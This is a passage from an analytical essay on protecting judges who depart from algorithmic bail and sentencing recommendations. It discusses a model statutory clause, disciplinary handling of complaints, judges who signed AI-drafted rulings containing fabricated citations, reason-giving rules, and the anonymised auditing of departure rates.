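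"Output" has to be broad because the tools vary. If the clause covered only recommendations, a judge who saw a risk score and no grid would have no recommendation to depart from. The clause also covers unapproved tools, but it protects only what the judge decides. Brazil bans putting confidential material into outside systems without safeguards, and a court with a similar ban could discipline a judge under paragraph 5 for pasting a sealed file into a public chatbot, whatever the chatbot answered.

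Paragraph 2 protects judges equally whether they followed an algorithmic output, departed from it or had none. Thomas Nowinski, the Chicago judge reassigned after a killing, may have had no risk score, but that would not affect his protection under this clause. The drawback is that a clause about AI becomes a general guarantee of judicial independence, which some legislators may not have meant to vote for. A country that already has a general guarantee with a working remedy could add only paragraph 3 and the second sentence of paragraph 2.

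The list of reprisals is long because general words leave room for denial. A court president can say, perhaps sincerely, that moving a judge to the traffic division is not "interference", but would find it harder to deny that it is a transfer. The list is narrower than the Secretary-General's wording in one respect, since it bars only inspections prompted by the content of a decision. A court could not pull every case in which one judge released someone against a detention recommendation, but it could pull 200 cases at random, or all of the year's cases, to see how the judge treats defendants of different races. A random or full-year review is also better at finding prejudice, because it includes the cases in which a biased judge followed a biased tool.

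Paragraph 3 is based on Hann-Invest. It stops a court's software from requiring a supervisor to click "approve" before it issues a release order. A prosecutor can still appeal and ask the higher court to suspend the release, because paragraph 5 preserves appeals. A larger panel can still take over a case before the judge has decided it, if the law allows that.

The test for misconduct is whether the same charge would stand if no tool existed. Signing a language model's order unread is misconduct under this test, because signing a clerk's draft unread would be just as bad. Detaining someone because of race is also misconduct, but misreading an out-of-state address is not. Officials could try to avoid the test by calling an unpopular decision a neglect of duty, and distinguishing error from misconduct requires a procedure that a short clause cannot provide.

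The rule puts the burden of proof on the officials who order a transfer because they hold most of the evidence about their reasons. This is the choice most likely to meet resistance. American law takes a similar approach to federal whistleblowers. If an official knew of an employee's disclosure and acted against the employee soon afterwards, the agency must show, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have done the same without the disclosure.

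Timing alone would not work as a test, because judges decide cases every day and every transfer would follow some decision within 12 months. Paragraph 6 therefore requires a complaint, public criticism or an alert that the officials knew about. Nowinski could have met that condition easily, since he moved about two months after the killing and the criticism was public. The court would then have had to show that the move would have happened anyway. His own request for it would be good evidence but should not be conclusive, because a judge may ask to leave when he expects to be forced out.

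Court presidents need to move judges for ordinary reasons, such as illness or a backlog, and may object that this burden would stop them from managing their courts for a year after any controversy. The clause therefore requires only proof, not the stricter whistleblower standard, and a staffing plan dated before the controversy would usually be enough. A drawback of the clause is that a judge who is bad at the job could get some undeserved delay from paragraph 6.

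According to the United Nations report, frameworks for AI are often policies, which create no legal obligations and provide no remedies. A promise in a court's AI strategy would have the same weakness, so the clause belongs in a statute or binding rules. It includes a 60-day limit and the power to suspend a measure because some harm cannot be reversed. If the Słupsk judge had won her 70 cases back after three years, other judges might already have decided many of them. The body that hears the complaint must also be independent in fact. Where a government controls the judicial council, giving the council this power would make matters worse, and an ordinary court would be safer.

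Nobody has tested a clause like this. It might change how judges decide, or judges might never use it and keep avoiding releases that could end up in the newspaper. A court that adopts it could survey its judges anonymously before adoption and a year later to see whether their fears change.

### What no clause can reach

The model clause binds officials, not voters. To reduce the pressure voters put on judges, a legislature has to change judicial elections, for instance by lengthening terms or replacing contested races with a yes-or-no vote on keeping the judge. Even with those changes, people could still campaign against a judge when the vote came.

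Newspapers and politicians are also free to attack a ruling, and in a democracy they should be. The clause can still govern officials who act in response. If members of Congress write a letter demanding a magistrate's removal, and the chief judge begins proceedings within 12 months of that public criticism, he must prove that he would have done so without it. The police and court security should handle threats of violence. When criticism is merely wrong, a court can let a spokesperson explain what the judge had to decide and what the law required, though its conduct rules may not permit this while a case is pending.

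The protective rule is hardest to apply to legislators who decide on reappointment. In Virginia, one of the states whose judges use a risk tool at sentencing, the General Assembly elects judges and decides whether to reappoint them. The clause's phrase "refusal to renew a term" would seem to cover such a vote. But a judge who lost it could hardly prove why each of 140 members voted as they did, and a court would be very reluctant to order a legislature to vote again. Publishing the reasons for a refusal might help a little. A single long term with no reappointment would remove the problem, but few legislatures are likely to give up their power over reappointment for this purpose.

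## Handling a complaint against a judge who departed

The model clause still allows discipline for misconduct, so someone has to decide whether each complaint describes misconduct or only a decision the complainant thinks was wrong. Disciplinary bodies were making this distinction long before courts used software, and most of what they worked out also applies to departures.

### Legal error and misconduct

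Discipline deals with a judge's behaviour, not with errors, which appeals correct. The CCJE's Opinion No. 27 (2024) largely repeated the Council of Europe's 2010 advice against disciplining judges for their rulings, but worded the exceptions as "malice, wilful default or serious misconduct". Disciplinary bodies should quickly reject complaints that concern only a decision. In *Independence of judges and lawyers*, Diego García-Sayán (2020), who held Satterthwaite's UN post before her, gave slightly different exceptions. He wrote that a mistake can justify discipline only if the judge acted in bad faith, meant to help or harm a party, or was grossly negligent.

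Neither list is much help on its own. "Serious misconduct" is circular, since misconduct is what the body is trying to identify, and an angry critic can call any release that ended in a death grossly negligent. *Judicial Discipline and Judicial Independence* (Lubet, 1998) quotes a more usable test from a Maine case, which is whether a reasonably prudent and competent judge would consider the ruling "obviously and seriously wrong in all the circumstances". A lawful release against a detention recommendation will seldom be wrong in that sense, because leaving the decision to the judge implies that competent judges will sometimes disagree with the tool.

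American bodies apply the same distinction through limits on their powers. The Arizona Commission on Judicial Conduct (2026) dismissed a complaint in March, explaining that it cannot overturn or amend a legal ruling and needs clear and convincing evidence of an ethical violation. In the federal courts, the chief judge of the circuit reviews a complaint first and can dismiss it if it relates directly to the merits of a ruling.

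Complaints about something other than a ruling still need evidence. The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), a legal blog, describes a complaint by the Justice Department against Judge James Boasberg over remarks he made at a meeting of the federal judiciary's governing body. Chief Judge Jeffrey Sutton dismissed it in December 2025 because the department had not backed its allegations with evidence, according to the Washington Examiner's *Judge dismisses DOJ misconduct complaint against Boasberg* (2026).

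The CCJE and García-Sayán both warn against vague grounds for discipline, which make it easy to punish a judge for a ruling while citing some other reason. Yet García-Sayán also repeats, without criticism, an earlier UN list of acceptable grounds that includes persistent failure to perform duties and conduct that brings the office into disrepute. The North Carolina rules that members of Congress wanted to use against the magistrate Teresa Stokes have almost the same wording. The CCJE is warier of grounds based on the judiciary's reputation, but it makes an exception for public confidence, which most critics of a release say they are defending. A judge's protection therefore depends heavily on how the disciplinary body interprets a complaint.

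### Why discipline for rulings is the gravest threat

Lubet, an American law professor who advised in several of the cases he discusses, uses discipline for "decisional conduct" to mean punishing a judge over the merits of a ruling. He argues that most other discipline does not harm judicial independence. A judge who fears punishment for fixing traffic tickets can still decide every case honestly. Even excessive limits on what judges may say in public mostly hurt the judges personally. But if a commission punishes a judge for a ruling, every colleague with a similar case has to consider how deciding it could affect them personally.

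Lubet's clearest example is J. Anthony Kline, a California appellate judge who wrote in a 1997 dissent that he could not in conscience follow a precedent of the state's supreme court. The dissent did not affect the outcome for the parties. Kline explained his reasons and promised to apply the precedent in a particular case if the supreme court ordered him to. The state's disciplinary commission still charged him with wilful misconduct, and the charge was pending when Lubet wrote.

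A disciplinary body that wants judges to feel safe has to dismiss weak complaints early, because a complaint can harm even a judge who is cleared. Howard Broadman, a California trial judge, ordered a woman to accept a contraceptive implant as a condition of probation, and an Alaska judge held a security hearing without the defendant or his lawyer. Lubet thinks the Alaska hearing was improper, and many people judged Broadman's order more harshly. Both judges escaped punishment, but only after lengthy hearings and at their own expense. Italian figures suggest that such outcomes are common. Questione Giustizia's *Analisi statistica delle sentenze* counts 199 disciplinary judgments by Italy's judicial council between February 2023 and December 2025, of which 82 were convictions and 94 acquittals.

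Critics of a ruling can also file a complaint about something else. Justice James Heiple of Illinois wrote a hugely unpopular ruling that returned an adopted child to his birth father. State legislators later opened an impeachment inquiry, officially about Heiple's conduct at traffic stops and some administrative matters. Lubet has little doubt that the ruling was a large part of the motive, since other Illinois judges had done worse without facing impeachment. An unpopular ruling may also be behind a complaint about a bail judge's late paperwork. One way to find out is to compare the case with how the body treated other judges whose paperwork was late.

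Lubet does not want absolute immunity, which would protect judges who decided cases by flipping a coin, as a few have done. He would consider discipline for a pattern of repeated, uncorrected legal errors, for denying someone basic rights, or for bad motives. He counts the availability of an appeal as a reason against discipline. He does not think good faith alone should protect a judge, because that would keep a sincere but incompetent judge in office forever. His exception for repeated errors concerns judges who fail to learn and apply the law, so it fits poorly with a bail judge who knows the law but often misjudges risk.

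### A procedure for sorting complaints

The person who investigates a complaint should not also decide it. The CCJE wants separate bodies for the two jobs. García-Sayán would accept a single council if the member who brings the charge takes no part in the judgment, which is more realistic for a small jurisdiction. Whoever receives the complaint can then ask four questions:

1. Does the complaint attack only the result? If so, dismiss it and tell the complainant how to appeal and by what date. The exception is a ruling outside the judge's powers, such as a jail sentence for an offence that carries only a fine.
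2. Is there separate evidence of bias, bad faith or neglect? It has to be something other than the decision, such as a remark, a payment, a recording of the hearing or a log showing that nobody opened the file.
3. Would the conduct be misconduct if no tool existed? Replace the tool with a probation officer's report, or the AI draft with a clerk's draft, and check how the body has treated that conduct before.
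4. Does the complaint use the departure itself as proof? Delete every reference to the tool's output. If what remains would not support a charge, dismiss the complaint.

The investigator can usually answer the first question from the complaint alone, before the judge has hired a lawyer. Answering the second may require a recording or a court log. The judge should have a chance to respond before any formal charge.

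The fourth question still matters when a complaint contains real evidence. Suppose a judge insulted a defendant and also departed from the recommendation. The body can punish the insult, but the departure should not make the penalty heavier.

Dismissing a complaint does not always protect the judge from punishment, because a court president can still transfer them. García-Sayán calls such measures "disguised sanctions" and includes pressure to resign or take extended leave among them. The CCJE wants any measure that works as a sanction to have the same procedural safeguards as a formal one. The investigator should therefore ask whether anyone proposed a transfer while the complaint was pending.

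### Four complaints about departures

The first complaint comes from the family of a murder victim. A judge released a man with the highest risk score, against a recommendation to detain him, and three weeks later he killed their relative. The family objects only to the result, so the commission should dismiss the complaint. The dismissal will seem cold, because an appeal can no longer help the family, so the letter should at least explain what the judge had to decide and why the commission cannot review that decision. To guard against hindsight, the commission can ask whether it would have upheld the same complaint the day before the killing.

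It might have done if the judge had skipped a required step. Brazil's judicial council, the CNJ, took a judge off duty for granting benefits to highly dangerous prisoners without hearing the prosecution and outside the situations that justify an emergency ruling. The council found serious misconduct even without intent or personal favouritism. The fault was in the procedure, and would have existed even if every prisoner had behaved perfectly. Similarly, a recording that showed the American judge refusing to let the prosecutor speak would be separate evidence, unlike the high score.

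In the second case, the law requires judges to consider a risk assessment, and one judge never looks at it. A judge who reads the score and gives it no weight has departed from it, which is lawful if the statute requires only consideration. Refusing to look is closer to misconduct, since a judge who refused to open any probation report would be in trouble too. Such a refusal fits some grounds for discipline quite well. For example, the Delaware Court on the Judiciary, in *In re Coppadge* (2013), cites a state constitution that allows discipline for "wilful and persistent failure" to perform a judge's duties.

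But Kline also refused to follow the law as it stood, and Lubet thinks the commission was wrong to charge him. It helped Kline that he refused openly, gave reasons and left a higher court free to correct him. A bail judge who writes in her orders that the assessment is unconstitutional should not be charged either, although her refusal, unlike Kline's dissent, affects defendants. If she keeps refusing after a higher court has ruled against her, her refusal becomes wilful. She has a much weaker defence if she ignores the reports and lets everyone believe she has read them.

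How a judge treats people is a separate matter from her decision to depart. Daniel Seiden, a city court judge in New York, did not want to move to new case-tracking systems. He agreed to a censure, but according to the ABA Journal's *'Stay out of my shorts,' other discourteous comments led to censure*, it was for abusive remarks to colleagues and officials, not for disliking the software.

The third complaint is that a judge follows recommendations to release white defendants but regularly detains Black defendants with the same scores, so her departures always disfavour one group. If race is the reason, this is misconduct whether or not she uses a tool. Racial motive is easiest to prove when the judge has said something that reveals it. Lubet describes a Massachusetts judge named King, who set unusually high bail for four Black defendants and then told a clerk that this was what Black people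 got for voting against his brother. The state's highest court censured him for his motive, not for the amount of bail.

Most prejudiced judges are more discreet. A lopsided pattern of departures justifies an investigation, in which the judge can explain her decisions and the investigator can compare whole files, including those of cases in which she followed the tool. The files may show a good reason for the decisions that look worst, such as a threat to a witness. Numbers alone will often fail to prove bias under a standard as demanding as Arizona's, so some biased judges will escape discipline. This makes appeals by the people they detain even more important.

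The fourth complaint concerns a departure without reasons. If the law requires reasons, omitting them is ordinarily a legal error, and the appeal court can send the order back. A judge who keeps omitting them after several reversals begins to fit Lubet's pattern of uncorrected error. If a rule requires reasons only for departures, the disciplinary body should check how it has treated judges who rejected a probation officer's advice without explanation. If it never disciplined them, it should not start with a judge who rejected an algorithm's recommendation. It should also check how much explanation the rule requires, since two words were enough in Kentucky.

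### Judges who signed rulings with invented citations

The fifth complaint is about following AI. A judge signs a draft written by a language model that cites cases that do not exist. The complaint is about more than the result, because the outcome may be right even if the cases are fake. If a clerk rather than a language model had made up the cases and the judge had never looked them up, the judge would have been careless. Whether that was misconduct would depend on how careless the judge had been and how often.

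Two American federal judges withdrew rulings for this kind of reason in July 2025. Julien Neals of New Jersey had declined to dismiss a securities class action in an opinion with misattributed quotations and misstated case outcomes. Henry Wingate of Mississippi had paused a state law against diversity programmes in public schools with an order that named parties who were not in the case, according to Insurance Journal's *Federal Judge in Mississippi Admits Staff Used AI to Draft Inaccurate Order* (2025). PYMNTS reported that an intern had used ChatGPT for Neals's opinion without permission, and that a law clerk had used Perplexity, an AI search tool, for Wingate's order. The Washington Times noted that both judges had signed the rulings. Both confirmed the use of AI only after the chairman of the Senate Judiciary Committee asked. Neals adopted a written AI policy for his staff. Before the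 judges explained themselves, Law360's *Fed. Judges Unlikely To Face Discipline For Possible AI Use* reported that neither was likely to face discipline.

In state courts, the reported penalties fell on lawyers. In May 2026, Georgia's supreme court barred prosecutor Deborah Leslie from appearing before it for six months. Reuters' *AI errors in murder case lead to discipline for Georgia prosecutor* (2026) reports that her misuse of AI had put fictitious citations into a trial court's order denying a murder defendant a new trial. In California, an appeal court fined a lawyer $5,000 for repeatedly citing fabricated cases. The court commissioner who approved an order containing such citations had since become a judge, according to the Daily Journal's *Commissioner, now judge, approved order with fake AI case citations* (2026).

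India's Supreme Court has used the strongest language, declaring in late February 2026 that a decision based on fake judgments is misconduct and not merely an error. The case began when a junior civil judge in Andhra Pradesh rejected objections in a land dispute by citing four precedents that did not exist. *Use of AI-Generated Non-Existent Judgments Amounts to Judicial Misconduct* (Nidhi, 2026) reports that the state's High Court accepted that the judge had acted in good faith and upheld the order.

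Accounts differ on where the citations came from. Shrivastava (2026) writes in *Use Of AI-Generated Fake Judgments* that a litigant had cited them, while SuperKalam, an exam-preparation site, reports that the judge admitted to using an AI tool for the first time and not checking its output. This matters for discipline because a judge misled by a party is less at fault than one who did the search. In May the Supreme Court asked the Bar Council of India, which regulates lawyers, to set up an expert committee, but made no formal order.

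In July, in a different case, the court set aside the orders of two company-law tribunals because the lower one had relied on invented precedents. It ruled that such a decision is "no decision in the eyes of law" and gave the tribunal two weeks to decide again, according to the IANS news agency report *SC Zero Tolerance for AI-Generated Fake Judgments* (2026). *Citing AI-Generated Fake Precedents Is Advocate Misconduct* (Mittal, 2026) reports that the court called relying on such precedents a "serious lapse" by judges and reserved the word "misconduct" for lawyers who cite them. That seems milder than February's declaration, though the court may not have meant to change the standard.

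The milder wording fits a first offence better. If the Andhra Pradesh judge did use the tool, the admission that nobody checked the citations is separate evidence of neglect, and it is also bad that all four were fake. But this was one order, apparently made in good faith, and higher courts could correct it. On Lubet's factors, a warning and training would be enough. A second order with invented cases, or lying about the first, would justify a formal charge. Harsh penalties could also encourage judges to hide their use of AI, so a disciplinary body should give real credit to a judge who corrects the ruling before anyone asks.

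### Whether following AI now carries more formal risk than departing

For drafts and legal research, a judge probably risks more by relying on AI than by departing from it. A judge who discards an AI draft breaks no rule in Spain or Brazil, while a Spanish judge who signs one unread may face liability. In July 2026 Italy's judicial council, the CSM, issued stricter recommendations, which rule out any use of AI that amounts to preparing rulings, assessing evidence independently or forming the judge's view. The CCJE warns against using ethical codes as disciplinary codes, but an Italian judge would still find it hard to explain an AI-written ruling. In Illinois, guidance from the state's lawyer-discipline agency (IARDC), *Thinking About Using Generative AI?*, reminds judges that their code of conduct applies fully to AI and that they remain responsible for every ruling.

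When a judge detains someone on a mistakenly high bail score, there is no invented case for an opponent to find, and the detained person can seldom prove that release would have been safe. In principle, a disciplinary body could still object to blind reliance on the score. In one disciplinary case, Brazil's CNJ faulted the approval of expert reports that calculated very large sums, because nobody had first asked for further explanation of the calculations. A judge who adopts a risk score without opening the file has done something similar, but someone would have to show that the judge didn't open it.

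Judges also risk more than formal discipline. Thomas Nowinski left his division in Chicago after a release, and Stokes faced a demand for her removal after another, although it is unclear whether either departed from a tool's recommendation. The known cases are a poor basis for comparing the risks, since reporters hear about withdrawn rulings and killings, and many commissions keep their lighter sanctions private. Still, they suggest that different tools put opposite pressures on judges, who are safer if they check a drafting assistant's work or don't use it, but safer if they follow a bail score's recommendation to detain.

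Disciplining judges for invented citations may also teach them only to check citations. A judge could verify every citation and still let the model do the reasoning. Anyone with a legal database can discover a fake case, but hardly anyone will notice that an AI summary left out the evidence that should have decided the matter. When an AI-assisted ruling goes wrong, the investigator should therefore ask what the judge read before signing it. The investigator should ask the same of a judge whose citations were all genuine if there is separate evidence that she signed without reading.

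## Recording reasons and departures without policing judges

Investigators need court records to find out what a judge read before signing, and so does anyone assessing whether the tool works. Without a record of departures, a court cannot tell whether judges reject recommendations far more often for one charge than for another, or whether no judge has rejected one in a year. But if the record names the judge behind each departure, an official can also use it to identify which judges to pressure.

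The U.S. Social Security Administration employs administrative law judges to decide disputed disability claims. In 1980 it announced that its Appeals Council would review the decisions of judges who allowed significantly more claims than a national sample. Krent and DuVall (2005) report in *Accommodating ALJ Decision Making Independence with Institutional Interests of the Administrative Judiciary* that a memorandum also warned of further steps if the high rates continued.

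The agency had a reasonable argument for reviewing awards. Claimants appeal only refusals, so mistakes in their favour would otherwise go unnoticed. The Appeals Council had also agreed more often with judges whose rates were below the median. Krent and DuVall nevertheless think the programme was probably meant to influence decisions. Congress had told the judges to assess each claim on its merits, and the agency came up with the idea that they should all allow about the same share. A judge could escape review by refusing claimants in close cases, without becoming any more accurate.

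### Three rules on reasons

A court can require judges to give reasons for every decision, only for departures, or not at all. Requiring no reasons adds no work for judges, but the court may not learn why they depart. In Virginia, for example, judges often send low-risk offenders to prison or jail although the state's risk tool recommends an alternative. Stevenson and Doleac (2018) note that some of these judges may want to be more lenient but feel that their area has too few alternatives. A count of departures alone would not distinguish a judge who distrusts the tool from one who has no treatment programme to send people to.

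Requiring reasons only for departures collects explanations where the judge and the tool disagree, which is where a court most needs them. New Jersey's bail law requires reasons both for departures and for all detentions. New Jersey Revised Statutes' *Notification to eligible defendant by court, conditions of release* (2021) requires a judge whose order is contrary to the risk assessment's recommendation to explain why in the document that authorises the release. New Jersey Revised Statutes' *Contents of pretrial detention order; temporary release* (2023) requires written findings and reasons for every detention, whatever the tool recommended.

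| Recommendation | Judge's order | What the judge must write |
|---|---|---|
| Release on certain conditions | Release on those conditions | No explanation |
| Release on certain conditions | Release on other conditions | An explanation |
| Release on certain conditions | Detention | Findings and reasons |
| No release | Release | An explanation |
| No release | Detention | Findings and reasons |

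When the tool recommends no release, the judge has to write something whether she orders detention or release, so the paperwork gives her no reason to detain. But it does give her a small reason to accept recommended conditions of release. If a hurried judge thinks a weekly meeting is unnecessary, she has to explain herself to drop it, but she can leave it in and move on to the next case. Krent and DuVall mostly accept workload goals but describe a similar danger with them. In a close case, a judge who is behind on her work may favour the outcome that takes less reasoning to write up.

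It used to be even easier for New Jersey judges to agree with the tool. Until May 2018, a court rule said that a no-release recommendation "may constitute sufficient evidence" for detention, so a judge who agreed with the recommendation could rely on it alone. The rule affected defendants such as Hassan Travis, who had the best possible scores, 1 and 1. The tool recommended against his release only because he was charged with first-degree robbery. In *State v. Jonathan Mercedes* (2018), the Supreme Court of New Jersey rewrote the rule. It held that a recommendation based only on the charge cannot justify detention by itself, except for murder and crimes that carry a life sentence. Judges may still "rely heavily" on a recommendation as part of a wider analysis.

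In New Jersey, a judge's failure to explain a departure is an error that a higher court can correct. In *State v. Baker* (2017), a trial judge departed from a detention recommendation without giving written reasons, and the Supreme Court of New Jersey sent the case back for them. This is the right kind of remedy because it produces the missing explanation without putting the judge's position at risk.

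UNESCO warns that judges may end up justifying their rejection of the tool instead of explaining their decision. Satterthwaite writes that such a change would seriously degrade the principle of reasoned decision-making. The warning applies most directly when judges must give reasons only for departing from a recommendation. A release order could then consist entirely of an argument about why a score of 6 overstates the risk, and the victim and the defendant might not learn why the judge believed the defendant would return to court.

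Still, an explanation of why the tool is wrong is sometimes the most useful thing a judge can write. The other defendant in the 2018 case, Jonathan Mercedes, faced drug charges a few weeks after a shooting. The tool recommended no release, partly because it had counted the shooting charges as pending when he allegedly committed the drug offences. The trial judge noticed this and did not rely on the recommendation. The Supreme Court agreed that the score was wrong and defined "pending charge" for future cases, but it found problems with the judge's other reasons. He had treated two drug convictions as one, given little weight to a history of nine missed hearings, and raised doubts about an informant too early in the case. The justices sent the case back because they could not tell how much these problems had affected the result. If the judge had only ticked a box marked "departed", they could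 not have separated the good reason from the bad ones.

The best rule is to require reasons about the person and the case for every decision, and to give judges a separate, optional field for reporting a suspected fault to whoever maintains the tool. Judges would then write about as much when they agree with a recommendation as when they depart from it, and the people who can fix a wrong definition in the tool would hear about it without waiting for an appeal.

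Writing reasons for every decision takes time. In 2017 New Jersey's courts dealt with 44,319 defendants charged on warrants, and judges granted 8,043 motions for detention, each of which already needed written reasons. If the remaining 36,000 or so defendants each required five more minutes of writing, that would add about 3,000 hours a year statewide. The true figure would be somewhat lower, since some of those releases already needed an explanation. A bigger worry is that judges would use stock phrases. Kentucky accepted explanations of a word or two for departures, and a court would learn nothing from orders that all say "low flight risk". Requiring at least one fact specific to the defendant would help, though a tired judge could add one mechanically too.

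### When Congress asked who was departing

The longest experience with recorded departures comes from sentencing guidelines. A guideline is a published range, usually based on the offence and the offender's record. It need not involve software, but a judge who sentences outside the range is in much the same position as one who rejects an algorithmic bail recommendation.

In April 2003 the U.S. Congress enacted the PROTECT Act (*Public Law 108–21*, 2003), which mostly concerned crimes against children. One part dealt with federal judges who sentenced below the guideline range. It required judges, the Justice Department and the Sentencing Commission, which writes the guidelines, to report more about sentencing. The Congressional Research Service's *The PROTECT (Amber Alert) Act and the Sentencing Guidelines* (2005) explains that the Act also required appeal courts to examine these departures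 afresh, whereas they had previously deferred to the trial judge.

Accounts of what Congress would receive differ. City Limits (2004) reported that courts now had to send it data on individual judges' departures. According to a 2004 letter from the Department of Justice, the Act required the Attorney General to report individual departures to Congress, and whether the department would appeal, unless he filed a suitable policy on reporting and appeals within 90 days. He filed one on 28 July 2003, a day before the deadline, so the duty never took effect. Congress could still obtain a judge's name in some circumstances.

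The department also set up its own reporting system. According to a FindLaw commentary, Attorney General John Ashcroft issued a memorandum the same day instructing prosecutors to accept departures only in rare cases and to report to the department within 14 days any departure a judge made over their objection. The reporting was partly ordinary legal work, because the department had to know about rulings to decide which ones to appeal. But the department was also a party to every federal prosecution, and it was collecting a record of the rulings it disliked.

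Chief Justice William Rehnquist objected in his New Year report. City Limits quotes his warning that people might see the law as an "ill-considered effort to intimidate individual judges". He did not claim that any judge had changed a sentence out of fear, and a fall in departure rates after April 2003 would not show that one had, because the Act changed the appeal standard and told the Commission to make departures substantially rarer at the same time as it expanded reporting. Then in January 2005 the Supreme Court made the guidelines advisory in *United States v. Booker*, which also ended the stricter appeal standard.

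The same records can also help the Sentencing Commission improve its guidelines. The U.S. Sentencing Commission's *2003 Report to the Congress* (2003), which the Act required, found that departures let courts handle unusual cases and give the Commission important feedback. If judges keep departing for the same kind of defendant, the range may be wrong. But this feedback depends on judges' willingness to depart openly. A judge who fears being reported can sometimes get the sentence she wants by taking a generous view of the facts that determine the range, and the Commission then sees a sentence that followed its guidelines.

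Virginia's guidelines put less pressure on judges in individual cases. A judge who departs from them must file written reasons, which the state can learn from, but nobody can appeal on the ground that she departed. Her job is less secure, because the General Assembly decides every eight years whether to reappoint her. A legislator who has her departure figures can then hold them against her without challenging a particular sentence.

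Legislators could criticize judges using figures on how often each one follows algorithmic recommendations. When Virginia's risk tool recommended an alternative to prison or jail, the strictest judges in Stevenson and Doleac's study followed the recommendation for around 20% of offenders and the most lenient for almost 70%. The median was about 40%. A legislator could accuse the strict judges of defying state policy or the lenient ones of being soft on crime, and the figures alone would not show whether either criticism was fair. Barring appeals removes one source of pressure, but judges who depend on reappointment also need limits on who receives their records.

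### What one judge's departure rate can show

Officials who do receive a judge's figures can easily read too much into them. Suppose that a court's departure rate is 30% and that one judge has departed in 16 of her 40 cases. If she were no different from her colleagues, she would be expected to depart in 12. Chance alone would move that number up or down, and the usual measure of how far is the standard deviation:

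√(*n* × *p* × (1 − *p*)) = √(40 × 0.3 × 0.7) ≈ 2.9

Here *n* is the number of cases and *p* is the court's departure rate. She is 4 departures above the expected number, or about 1.4 standard deviations. This is weak evidence, because about one judge in nine would reach 16 or more by chance. In a court with 30 such judges, three or four would do so in any year, and probably different ones the next.

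Now suppose she has departed in 160 of 400 cases. Her rate is still 40%, but the expected number is 120, with a standard deviation of about 9.2, so she is about 4.4 standard deviations above it. Luck is no longer a plausible explanation, but her mix of cases may explain the difference. In the invented figures below, every judge departs in 20% of minor theft cases and 45% of domestic violence cases.

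| Type of case | Every judge's departure rate | Share of the court's cases | Her cases | Her departures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minor theft | 20% | 60% | 80 | 16 |
| Domestic violence | 45% | 40% | 320 | 144 |
| All | 30% for the court | 100% | 400 | 160 |

A judge may depart from recommendations as often as her colleagues in each type of case, yet have an unusual overall departure rate only because the court assigns her most of the domestic violence cases. Comparing judges within each type of case would reveal this, if the court's categories capture what makes the cases different. Assigning cases at random works better because it gives judges a similar mix of cases over time, even in ways that nobody recorded.

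Even a real difference in departure rates would not show that she decides badly. In the mid-Atlantic city where most bail judges did worse than the tool, the better judges departed about as often as the rest. A large gap that remains after these comparisons is a reason to look at her decisions, but her colleagues may be the ones who should depart more often.

### Who should see a judge's name

France has one of the strictest laws on comparing judges. Since March 2019, it has banned anyone from reusing the identities of judges and court clerks to evaluate, analyse, compare or predict their professional practices. Offenders face up to five years in prison. The ban prevents companies from selling profiles of individual judges and would stop a newspaper from ranking judges on meaningless differences, such as 16 departures against 12.

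The French ban also makes useful research risky. Angelova and colleagues had to compare 62 judges individually, and a French team would need the court to remove the names before trying anything similar. The ban does less to protect judges from pressure within the courts, because Parliament wrote it mainly for the reuse of published rulings, and a court president already knows who decided what.

Stevenson and Doleac lean the other way, arguing that voters have great power to shape judges' decisions, and that scrutiny is more effective and fairer to defendants when it lasts for a judge's whole term instead of rising just before an election. This has some force where judges are elected, since it is hard to justify letting voters choose a judge but not know how she decides. But they can read her orders and attend her hearings. A departure rate adds very little unless it comes with the number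 and types of cases, which are the details an attack advertisement is most likely to leave out.

A court cannot keep all of this secret. Where bail orders are public, a journalist can count them. But the court can still decide what it compiles and who receives it. The arrangement below would suit a court that mainly wants to find faults in its tool and help its judges improve.

| Who | What they see | For how long | For what purpose |
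|---|---|---|---|
| The judge | Her own decisions beside the court's average for each type of case | As long as she serves | To learn from them |
| A colleague trained to advise | Her figures, if she agrees | Until they have talked | To advise her |
| An independent statistics office | All decisions, with codes in place of names | Five years | To find faults in the tool and patterns by race |
| Court presidents, evaluators, prosecutors, legislators and the public | Totals for the whole court | No limit | To judge the tool and the local rules |
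| The disciplinary body | Named files relevant to one complaint | Until the case ends | To decide that complaint |

Keeping the codes for five years is a compromise. Deleting them after one year would protect judges better, but a year of decisions is rarely enough to tell a bad judge from an unlucky one. In the earlier example of a bail judge who departed often, it took more than three years to tell. Keeping the records forever would let a future government demand ten years of departure records for judges it wanted to remove. Someone outside the court's management should hold the key that connects codes to names. The rule should forbid using the key for promotion or evaluation, because people tend to find new uses for data once they have it.

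Advice from a colleague has precedents. Krent and DuVall mention that the US Department of Labor introduced peer review among its administrative law judges, although a bad review probably hurt only a judge's pride. Judges may listen more readily when nothing else is at stake. The colleague should discuss only cases that the judge has finished, because commenting on a pending case, however politely, would interfere with it as the registrations judge did in Croatia.

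Totals can also identify individual judges. In a courthouse with two bail judges, each can work out the other's figures by subtracting her own from the total, and so can a court president who knows one judge's figures. Such a court should combine its figures with those of neighbouring courts.

The statistics office also needs a way to act on what it finds. Suppose the judge behind code 17 consistently departs against Black defendants, and the pattern remains after the office compares similar cases. Krent and DuVall point out that appeals, which review one case at a time, cannot deal with systematic racial bias. If nobody could connect the code to a name, the court would know it had a prejudiced judge but would have to leave her in place. The office should be able to ask the disciplinary body to open the key that links codes to names, and the body should agree only when a pattern suggests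 misconduct, not merely because a judge departs often.

### Whether a ban on "inspection" covers anonymous audits

Paragraph 20 of the United Nations Secretary-General's report says that a judge's departure from an algorithmic recommendation should not lead to "inspection", but it does not define the word. A court that takes this literally might think it has to stop studying departures altogether. A United Nations training text for judges had already used nearly the same words in 2023, also without a definition, and added that human control over AI has to be effective.

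The narrower reading is more convincing, because "inspection" appears in a list with reprisals, sanctions and disciplinary regimes, all of which are directed at a particular judge. The word also has an official meaning in Spain, France and Italy, where an inspectorate's findings about a judge can start disciplinary proceedings. The Secretary-General lists the monitoring of AI systems, and whether they have enough oversight, among the common challenges they raise for human rights, so he probably did not mean to forbid studying how judges use them. According to CADE, UNESCO's later guidelines for courts cover auditability, though that may refer mainly to the systems themselves.

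A ban on inspection should therefore not cover anonymous audits. Without them, a court could not pool its cases to test whether judges catch the tool's errors, and the public would have to trust without evidence that oversight is effective. The audits must keep judges anonymous in practice, and removing names from files does little if the auditor works with the judge and recognises their phrasing. Auditors from another county who read transcripts instead of listening to recordings would be less likely to identify the judge.

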